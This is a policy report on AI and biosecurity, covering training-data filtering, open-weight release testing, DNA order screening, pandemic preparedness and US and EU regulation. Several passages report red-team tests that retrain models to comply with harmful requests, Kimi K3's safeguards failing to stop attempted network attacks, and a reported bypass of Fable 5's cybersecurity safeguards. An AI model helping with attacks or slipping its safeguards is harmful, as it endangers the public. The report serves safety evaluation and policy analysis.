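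Developers of biological design tools already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that two well-known tools, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out large sets of viral data, although nobody had established how well this filtering holds up if someone retrains the model. Language model developers have been slower. Reflection AI removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training text, but describes filters for particular harms as future work.

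Some researchers object that governments could use the same methods to remove history or political ideas. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) adds that someone who filters or alters public data can influence other companies' models without those companies knowing. These concerns are a good reason for developers to publish which subjects they remove and let outsiders check, but a weaker reason not to filter at all, because censors can already delete documents without learning how from biosecurity research.

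### Testing the worst case before release

A safety test of an open-weight model is misleading if it measures the model with its refusals intact. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to imitate a capable attacker before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, by retraining the model to be as capable as possible in biology. The retrained model still scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI placed below its High threshold, and at most slightly above other open models.

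The experts in the 2025 survey had linked o3's level of skill at virology questions to a fivefold rise in risk, so this comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its Inkling models, retraining them to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no new help with biological weapons. It also let four outside organisations test Inkling before release. Other developers disclose much less. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results from tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards.

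Even a thorough test can become outdated, because people will find better ways to retrain and use a model after its release, and a published model stays available to anyone who learns them. Developers should therefore release a model's weights only if its tested capabilities are well below the level they consider dangerous.

### The marginal-risk argument

Developers of open-weight models usually justify a release by its marginal risk, arguing that if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes this case partly by noting that, on most of its biology tests, some other open model already scored as well or nearly as well. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly found that Code World Model was no better than comparable open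 models.

The argument is sound for a single release, but it can fail for a long series of them, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release adds 5 percent to the risk and everyone considers 5 percent immaterial, the risk doubles after 15 releases, though no developer has added an amount that its own rules would count as significant. Something like this chain of comparisons already exists, since Reflection AI compared Beam with gpt-oss and Inkling, whose developers had justified release by comparison with earlier open models.

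Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning no material increase over comparable open models, although Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen questions (by less than a point). Reflection AI based this rating partly on a trial in which 20 people without scientific training spent five hours planning how to make a dangerous virus. The ten who used Beam averaged 0.4 points, and the ten who used Kimi K3 averaged 6.6. Most people in both groups scored zero, and Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

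The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody in it worked without a model. It was also very small. If a model enabled one novice in 20 to succeed, a group of ten would have no successes 60 percent of the time. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56 points, about 85 percent of the group's total. Reflection AI treats this person as an outlier, but the danger comes from the rare user who does unusually well, so this result may be the most informative in the trial.

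A better rule would combine marginal risk with a fixed limit. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would advance the abilities of open models and whether an attacker could retrain it to reach High. Only the answer to the second question stays the same when competitors release new models. Thinking Machines calls evidence that a model doesn't advance dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient", and also considers whether the model makes existing abilities easier to use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, which would give developers options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. If only one developer respects a fixed limit, however, it loses users to the others and prevents little harm.

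### Delaying the release

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights some months later. Thinking Machines favours widening access in stages, from a few users to the public and then perhaps to open weights, with the developer free to stop at any stage. During the hosted period, the developer can see how people try to misuse the model and can still respond.

Delaying a release for testing is useful only if the results can change the decision to release. Government agencies tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, before its release. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, they found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot published the weights after the tests.

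Delaying a model's release probably also helps less in biology than in cybersecurity. Software companies can fix many flaws within weeks if they get early access to a model that finds them, but a few months is a short time to develop a vaccine or improve a hospital system. A rival can also cancel the benefit by publishing an equally capable model first.

### Duties on hosting sites

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face. Governments could require these sites to ask for a worst-case test report before listing a very capable model, and to remove altered versions advertised as having no safeguards. Such rules would inconvenience novices who can't alter a model themselves, but would do little against skilled users, who could get the files from another country or from each other.

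Companies that rent out computers may be a better target. Beam's 501 billion parameters take up about 250 gigabytes even in a compact format, far more than a home graphics card can hold. Most people who want to use a model of that size must therefore rent hardware or use a company that runs the model for them. A company that runs the model could apply the same classifiers and account checks as OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that only rents out machines usually can't see what its customers ask the model, and inspecting their work would expose all its customers' private data, so it could do little more than check who they are.

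This would also be temporary. Epoch AI estimates that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading models' performance within a year. If every hosting company took part, people without their own servers might have to wait up to a year, instead of four months, for an unmonitored model that capable. In the earlier example, that would raise the averted risk from 0.4 points to as much as 1.2. But some companies would refuse, and attackers could use those.

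### International agreement

No single country can control the supply of open-weight models. DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiMo are Chinese, Mistral is French, and Beam, Inkling and gpt-oss are American. If the United States alone banned the release of models above some level of biological ability, Americans could still download the Chinese ones.

An international agreement could be quite narrow. Governments would have to agree on a test, a score above which developers may not publish weights, and who runs the test, but not about AI in general. They would share a reason to agree, since none of them would be safe from a pandemic that started elsewhere. Checking compliance would be unusually easy, because inspectors could download any published model. But they would find a violation only after it was too late to reverse, so the agreement would need to require testing before release. Developers and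 governments may resist that, since it means showing an unreleased model to foreigners.

### What openness is good for

Restricting open weights has drawbacks, including for safety. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open models. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study the effects of filtering.

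Open weights also make independent scrutiny easier. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2 because it could download the model and run it on its own servers, whereas outside reviewers of closed models see what the company decides to show them. But scrutiny after publication can't prevent misuse of that model. Developers could give researchers and governments secure access to the weights before publication. This would provide much of the same benefit, as long as they didn't choose only friendly reviewers.

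Open models appeal to poorer countries because they offer independence from foreign companies. A university or hospital can adapt an open model to local languages and needs, keep patients' data on its own computers, and use the model without paying for every request or risking losing access. These benefits rarely require the newest model or detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so filtering and short delays would preserve most of them.

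The exception is scientists who study dangerous diseases in the countries where those diseases occur. A filtered model would help them less, and they may struggle to get the complete one, since Anthropic at first offered its restricted model only to American organisations. If developers withhold this knowledge from open models, vetted access to the complete model has to include laboratories in poorer countries.

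## Would checking DNA orders and preparing for outbreaks save more lives?

Checking DNA orders and preparing for outbreaks would probably save more lives if deaths from all outbreaks count. Early detection, protective equipment and fast vaccines save people from natural pandemics as well as deliberate ones, and natural pandemics have killed tens of millions since 1918. If only AI-assisted attacks count, the comparison is much closer, and nobody has measured how many attacks either approach would prevent.

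Measures outside the model also don't depend on which model somebody used. A classifier protects only one company's model, but a DNA seller can check an order the same way whether the customer took advice from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook. Checking DNA orders makes an attempt less likely to succeed, while outbreak response makes a release less likely to become an epidemic and reduces deaths if it does.

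### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order DNA online from specialist companies, which build the sequence and post it to them. Synthesis screening adds three steps. The seller compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the material, and it keeps a record of the order.

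Even if the first two checks miss something, investigators can use the record to trace an outbreak back to a purchase. New American rules require sellers to keep records for at least eight years, which is nearly as long as the anthrax inquiry lasted and far longer than AI companies typically keep deleted chats.

Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2009 leading sellers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

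Software for screening DNA orders is cheap. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free tools as well as commercial ones, so the main expense is probably the staff who follow up flagged orders. Sellers that pay for this work have to compete with sellers that don't, which helps explain why many DNA companies want the government to require screening.

There is no public estimate of the share of dangerous orders that screening stops. The headline estimate in the 2025 forecasting survey covers screening and model safeguards together. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set measurable targets for screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests.

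Screening DNA orders can affect only attacks that involve made-to-order DNA. It would have made no difference to the 2001 anthrax letters if, as investigators concluded, the sender took the bacteria from his own laboratory.

### The rules so far

The United States first tied screening to research money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes an April 2024 policy that required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from sellers that screen orders. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace the policy. The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027.

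NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the new policy requires federally funded scientists to buy DNA from certified suppliers, whose screening systems the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that also works on biological threats.) Suppliers must verify customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

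This is much stronger than the 2024 version, which relied on sellers to vouch for themselves. But it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president could revise it. It also gives NIST a lot of work without guaranteed funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the money would arrive, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

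Only Congress can set rules for the whole American market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules, and auditors would test sellers at random intervals. Courts could order individuals who break the rules to pay up to $500,000 and companies up to $750,000. To limit the burden on science, the bill would allow faster checks for universities with a good record and exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer checks.

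A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

| Place | Rule | Status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Issued November 2026, full effect October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and their suppliers |
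| United States | Senate and House bills | In committee | In the Senate bill, everyone who sells to people in the United States |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposed by the European Commission in December 2025 | Companies that sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Published October 2024, voluntary | Sellers and users of synthetic DNA |

American screening rules may spread even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies will adopt screening to keep access to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for companies that sell only in their own countries.

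In June 2026, 69 people signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organise the letter, reproduces it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives of DNA companies such as Twist Bioscience, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. People with such different views could agree because the letter calls the evidence on present AI danger "genuinely mixed" and makes a case for screening that doesn't depend on that evidence.

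Some signatories also had an interest in the outcome. Compulsory screening costs AI companies almost nothing, since DNA sellers do the work, and large sellers that already screen would gain if their competitors had to do the same. These interests are a reason to read the details of any law closely, but they don't weaken the case for screening, which scientists were making long before chatbots existed.

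### RAND's nine measures

Screening is one layer of a broader defence. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a strategy that RAND published in August 2026. RAND looked at what different kinds of attacker could do at each stage before an attack, then chose nine mitigations that would hinder them at different points. It focused on disasters at least ten times the size of the COVID-19 pandemic.

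The nine have four aims, as Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes them. RAND matches these aims to attackers only in broad terms:

| Aim | Example | Attackers it should affect most |
|---|---|---|
| Control access to dangerous information | Give only vetted scientists the biological data that would be easiest to misuse | Individuals with few resources |
| Control access to materials | Screen DNA orders | Individuals with few resources |
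| Detect misuse early | Combine warnings from AI companies and suppliers | Attackers who can get past access controls |
| Deter attacks | Prepare hospitals and vaccines so that an attack achieves less | States and other well-resourced groups |

RAND considers access controls necessary but not sufficient, because some attackers may be able to get what is withheld from other sources. A lone novice may have no other source, but a state has its own scientists, laboratories and suppliers, so the controls may barely hinder it. RAND therefore wants to convince such an attacker that an attack would fail or not be worth it.

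The argument for detection is that each company sees only part of what a person does. An odd question to a chatbot and an odd purchase from a laboratory supplier usually have innocent explanations, but together they may justify a closer look. RAND therefore calls for a central system for sharing information. Such a system would pose the same risk to innocent scientists as sharing information between AI companies.

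Deterrence is the least certain benefit of preparing for outbreaks. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* bases a national strategy on a similar idea. A government that wants a military advantage might well abandon a biological weapon if its target could contain the outbreak within weeks. A cult that expects the end of the world might not make that calculation, and a reckless amateur might not know how well prepared the target was. But unlike a threat to retaliate, better hospitals and vaccines would save lives even if they deterred nobody.

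Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, said on a RAND podcast (2026) that no single measure is foolproof but each makes an attack harder. RAND bases its case on reasoning about attackers, and nobody has tested how much any of the nine measures would reduce the risk. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) also favours combining measures, including disease surveillance, checks before DNA synthesis and removing dangerous information from models.

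### Why a few days matter

An uncontrolled outbreak grows by multiplication. If infections double every *d* days, acting *s* days sooner means that the number of infections at the time of action is smaller by a factor of

2^(*s*/*d*).

If infections double every five days, they double three times in 15 days, so acting 15 days sooner means acting when there are one eighth as many (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). If they double every ten days, there would be about a third as many.

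Whether this also means one eighth as many deaths depends on what happens next. Suppose that each infected person infects two others about five days later, and that protective measures then block 60 percent of transmission. Each person now infects only 0.8 others on average, so the outbreak shrinks. If 1 percent of infected people die, an early and a late response compare as follows:

| | Infections when measures start | Infections afterwards | Deaths |
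|---|---|---|---|
| Acting 15 days sooner | 1,000 | 2,000 | 30 |
| Acting later | 8,000 | 16,000 | 240 |

If the measures block only 40 percent of transmission, each infected person still infects 1.2 others and the outbreak keeps growing, but more slowly, with new infections doubling about every 19 days. Acting 15 days sooner delays the epidemic by about six weeks instead of ending it. That delay saves lives only if hospitals or vaccine makers can use the time.

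#### Detection

Public health agencies can find an outbreak sooner by testing more patients with unexplained illness and by testing sewage for genetic material from pathogens. A system that detects an outbreak when one person in 80,000 is infected, instead of one in 10,000, finds it three doublings earlier, or 15 days in the example. Officials can easily lose those days while they confirm the result and debate how to respond.

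A health agency doesn't need to know whether an outbreak is deliberate before it responds. In the Oregon outbreak of 1984, the long delay in recognising sabotage held up the criminal case far more than it did treatment. Attribution matters more for deterrence, since a state that expects to escape blame has less to fear. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that timely detection and attribution are central because most people expect an attacker to act covertly. It also says that the technologies for a strong defence now largely exist but that nobody has joined them into one system.

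#### Protective equipment

Masks, respirators and cleaner indoor air have an advantage over drugs and vaccines because they can work before anyone understands the disease. A respirator filters airborne particles whether the virus is familiar or new. Governments can buy masks and respirators in advance, but these protect people only if they arrive in time, fit and are worn.

Nurses and people who supply food, water and electricity need it first, because if they fall ill or stay at home, people will also die from causes other than the infection. In the example above, the outbreak still grows when 40 percent of transmission is blocked but shrinks when 60 percent is, so several modest measures together can shrink an outbreak that would keep growing under any one of them.

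#### Vaccines

The first COVID-19 vaccines to complete large trials reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Many governments now hope to cut that to 100 days, but even this would be too slow on its own. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows about a million-fold in 100 days, if it doesn't run out of people to infect. If other measures lengthen the doubling time to 19 days, it grows about 40-fold. Fast vaccines help most in countries that can also slow the spread while they wait.

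Much of the work of preventing deaths can happen before an outbreak. A researcher who works on AI-assisted bioengineering argues in War on the Rocks that current tools can modify known viruses but can't invent wholly new ones, so defence depends mainly on the ability to counter known viruses. The researcher also thinks that stronger safeguards on chatbots would do relatively little, because specialised design tools matter more for creating a changed virus. This argument applies better to skilled teams than to novices, who would struggle to use such tools without a chatbot to explain them.

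### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI models that cause the concern could also speed up this work. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (July 2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense urged the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and new treatments. Britain is already setting up an institution for this purpose.

The UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026 with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million more in credits for their models and computing. The lab will start with early detection and with faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer carried. It will work with the country's public health, animal health and defence science agencies. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company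 that builds AI models for biology, will also take part.

CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that the government is spending another £65 million on countermeasures against pathogens. Together with the lab, that is £165 million, or about $220 million. At the $8.75 million per life that the US government uses, the spending would be worthwhile if it saved 25 lives in total. Almost any useful improvement in pandemic response would save that many, but a new institution may not produce one.

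The lab will be an independent non-profit, but up to two thirds of its announced resources will come from two companies whose products help to create the risk. Counting the credits at face value exaggerates this share, because they probably cost the companies less than list price to provide, and the lab can't pay salaries with them. Credits still influence research, because a team that builds its systems around free access to Claude or GPT models will find it hard to switch later and may hesitate to criticise the supplier.

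The two sides also know each other well. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026; the sums are in pounds, not euros) quotes Matt Clifford praising the lab. Clifford leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the British prime minister on AI. Such moves are common in a small field and are not evidence of impropriety, but they are a good reason for clear rules.

The conflict of interest is limited as long as the lab works on detection and vaccines, since a finding about sewage monitoring doesn't threaten any company's product. It would become serious if the lab started judging whether a partner's model was safe to release. Britain already has the AI Security Institute for that, and gave it an extra £120 million in the same announcement. The lab could protect its independence by publishing the terms of the credits and paying its core costs from public money. Its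 contracts should also say that companies can't withdraw support because of an unwelcome result. The government has promised a scientific advisory committee but had not named its members when it announced the lab.

### Comparing lives and costs

Righetti's headline estimate was 12,000 extra deaths a year if AI helped far more people to make a virus, but the average on his assumptions may be nearer 50,000. In his scenario, controls on models could prevent at most that many deaths a year, and only if they worked perfectly and forever.

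RAND's figures for natural pandemics are about 7 million confirmed deaths from COVID-19 and 50 to 100 million deaths from the 1918 influenza. Using the lower figure for 1918, the two pandemics killed 57 million people, or about 530,000 a year since 1918. A response that prevented a tenth of these deaths would save 53,000 lives a year on average. Medicine may have improved too much since 1918 for that pandemic to count. COVID-19 alone averages about 65,000 deaths a year over the same period, and preventing a tenth of those would save 6,500 lives a year.

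| Measure | Average lives saved per year |
|---|---|
| Perfect controls on models, in Righetti's scenario | 12,000 to 50,000 |
| Response that prevents a tenth of natural pandemic deaths | 6,500 to 53,000 |

The ranges are similar, but the first row is based on perfect controls and an AI effect that no trial has found. The second is based on a modest improvement in the response to natural outbreaks, which have already killed millions. It leaves out the victims of deliberate attacks whom a better response would also save. Screening has no row because nobody has a reliable estimate of its effect alone. It can't prevent natural outbreaks, so it can only save lives by preventing the same deliberate attacks that controls on models aim to stop.

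The measures partly substitute for one another, so success with one weakens the case for the others. Suppose that deliberate attacks would kill 14,000 people a year, and that model controls, screening and faster response would each halve the deaths that remained. Together they would cut deaths to 1,750 a year. The last measure added would prevent only 1,750 of these deaths a year, though it would have prevented 7,000 on its own. Faster response would still keep its full value against natural disease.

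Costs are harder to compare. Model safeguards and screening are fairly cheap to run, and much of the burden falls on scientists whose questions or orders they delay. Preparedness costs far more. Governments must stockpile equipment and maintain laboratories and vaccine factories that they may not need for years, and politicians are tempted to cut this spending as memories of the last pandemic fade. Even so, saving 6,500 lives a year, valued at $8.75 million each, would justify spending about $57 billion a year worldwide.

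AI companies pay for their classifiers, DNA sellers pay for screening and governments pay for vaccines, so cutting one would rarely fund another. The three measures do compete for political attention, though. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening necessary but only one tool among many. 王 reports that she wants more resources for vaccines and hospitals, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

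## What do governments require, and what has been proposed?

American state laws require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for biological risk and follow it, but they let each company decide how strict its plan is. The European Union also requires developers to reduce the risk, and it can impose much larger fines. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Even so, the US government forced a model off the market in June 2026, using an export-control order that apparently concerned hacking rather than biology.

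### Who has to do what

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in early July with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law and the first to require outside audits. The EU's AI Act is older and covers many other uses of AI.

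| Law | Developers with the full duties | Main duty on biological risk | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose models pose "systemic risk" | Test for the risk and reduce it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
| California SB 53 | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a plan and follow it | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
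| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | As in New York | January 2027 (plan and audits from January 2028) |

The state laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, is capable enough for the extra duties to apply, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules.

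Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to a model's ability in biology, and revenue is a worse one. O'Brien and colleagues showed that this ability also depends on what developers leave out of the training text. Under the state laws, a smaller developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but the main fines apply only to large developers. A start-up could publish the weights of a very capable model and ignore the reporting rule without risking those fines.

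### What counts as a catastrophe

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For biological risks, the model must contribute by providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon.

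The definition suits the epidemics that forecasters worry about better than it suits past attacks. Neither of the two best-known biological attacks in the United States would clearly have met the casualty test. The Oregon attack made 751 people ill, but only 45 went to hospital. The anthrax letters infected 22 people.

Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main fines, and the cases are civil. The easiest case to prove would be that a company broke a promise in its plan. For example, if a company promised to test each new model with its safeguards off and then released one without doing so, the attorney general could seek a fine even if nobody had been hurt. The same applies to a materially false statement about biological risk, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

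A case over an unreported outbreak would be much harder. The attorney general would have to prove that:

- the outbreak killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or caused the required property damage
- the model gave expert-level help with making or releasing the weapon
- this help contributed materially to the harm
- the information was not already public in a similar form.

Expert-level help and a material contribution are separate requirements, and a model can give expert-level help without contributing materially. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, for example, some of the biology instruction was expert-level, but the plans showed no material uplift.

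The laws don't define "materially contribute". The phrase probably doesn't require proof that the attack would have failed without the model, so a company could be responsible even if the attacker might have succeeded alone. No court appears to have ruled on this.

A company's lawyers would probably concentrate on the last point. The laws exclude information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form", and much of the biological information a model can provide comes from published papers. A court would have to decide whether a finished answer is substantially similar to facts scattered across dozens of those papers. The public source must be something other than an AI model of this general kind, so a company can't use the exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot would have given the same answer.

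### Reports that come too late

Under all three state laws, a company must report misuse of a model for biology to the state only after the misuse has caused harm. If the company blocks somebody's attempt to make a weapon, it has no duty to report the attempt. Anthropic would not have had to report any of its five biological cases, since nobody has linked them to an illness. The theft of a model's weights is also reportable only if it leads to death or injury.

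California gives developers 15 days to report a qualifying incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A spreading epidemic, which can grow a lot in 15 days, would presumably meet that condition.

New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting requirements. The office could ask for reports of serious attempts as well as completed attacks without a new vote by the legislature, but it would have to decide how to treat dual-use research. The laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which protects innocent scientists but prevents outsiders from checking what the companies reported. Each state will instead publish yearly summaries without names, starting with California in 2027.

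### Fines for breaking a plan

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The company would take in $30 million in about 13 hours. The pressure on a company is greater than the maximum fine alone, because a fine would also bring bad publicity and could help victims who sue. But the maximum is still small compared with the value of releasing a model on time.

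*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the California law doesn't require developers to mitigate catastrophic risk. This slightly overstates the problem, because a developer must describe how it applies safeguards, and the state can fine it for not doing what it described. But the law sets no minimum standard, so a company can comply by writing an undemanding plan and following it.

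A company can also weaken its plan, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2 two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, and this rule could have required at most a public explanation. The fines may encourage companies to promise less, since a vague plan is hard to violate. New York's requirement that developers describe their methods "in detail" helps slightly.

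The Illinois audit makes it harder for a company to hide a broken promise. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the bill's engrossed text, an official version from before it became law, the auditor sees the company's unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the company. The company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

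However, the audit covers compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to test whether the model could help someone cause an outbreak. A company that followed a weak plan could get a clean report.

### The European approach

Article 55 of the EU AI Act depends less on what a company promises and applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this risk by the models' reach or by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety" and other public interests that can spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. One example the European Commission gives is lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons.

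Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. ARI found no duty to mitigate in California.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet these duties under the EU AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and reassess it until it is acceptable. The code keeps some of the weakness of California's law because developers write their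 own criteria for acceptable risk, but the European Commission can challenge them.

The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, and doesn't have to prove that anyone died. The EU AI Act's *Article 101* limits the fine to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Its enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will use them.

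### Washington relies on cooperation

Congress has not passed a comparable law for frontier models, and the federal government mostly tests them with the developers' consent. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. A month is long enough to run question sets and interview specialists, but too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

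On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court. But if a company wrote its promises from the accord into the plan that California requires, the state could fine it for breaking them.

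Under their state laws, California and New York can let developers follow a federal reporting standard if it is at least as strict. Illinois can do the same, but only if the federal standard also requires equivalent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill, would stop applying altogether if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. A national standard would be simpler for everyone, but if it were weak and displaced the state laws, it could remove the only binding American rules on biological risk from these models.

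### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, a few days after Fable 5's public launch, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Bloomberg, the commerce secretary's letter required a licence for any such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties (carried in Business Standard as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*).

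Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, rather than try to separate users by nationality. The article calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, though he cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports the company's understanding that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the administration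 gave no explanation of its own at the time. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

The same legal route might work for a model with dangerous biological abilities. It was extremely fast, which would matter if someone found a way around the biology safeguards on a widely used model. It also applied to a model that had already been on sale, which a promise to test before release can't do.

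However, nationality is a poor test of biological risk. The licence requirement would not have applied to the man suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, an American who worked at an Army laboratory. Export controls would also do little to restrict open-weight models, because American export rules generally exempt published technology.

The lack of a published reason is a more basic problem. A government that doesn't have to show evidence can remove a safe model as easily as a dangerous one, and companies can't tell from the order what to fix. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a process could still allow an emergency order if officials had to explain it to a court or an independent panel within days.

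### Britain, China and the biological weapons treaty

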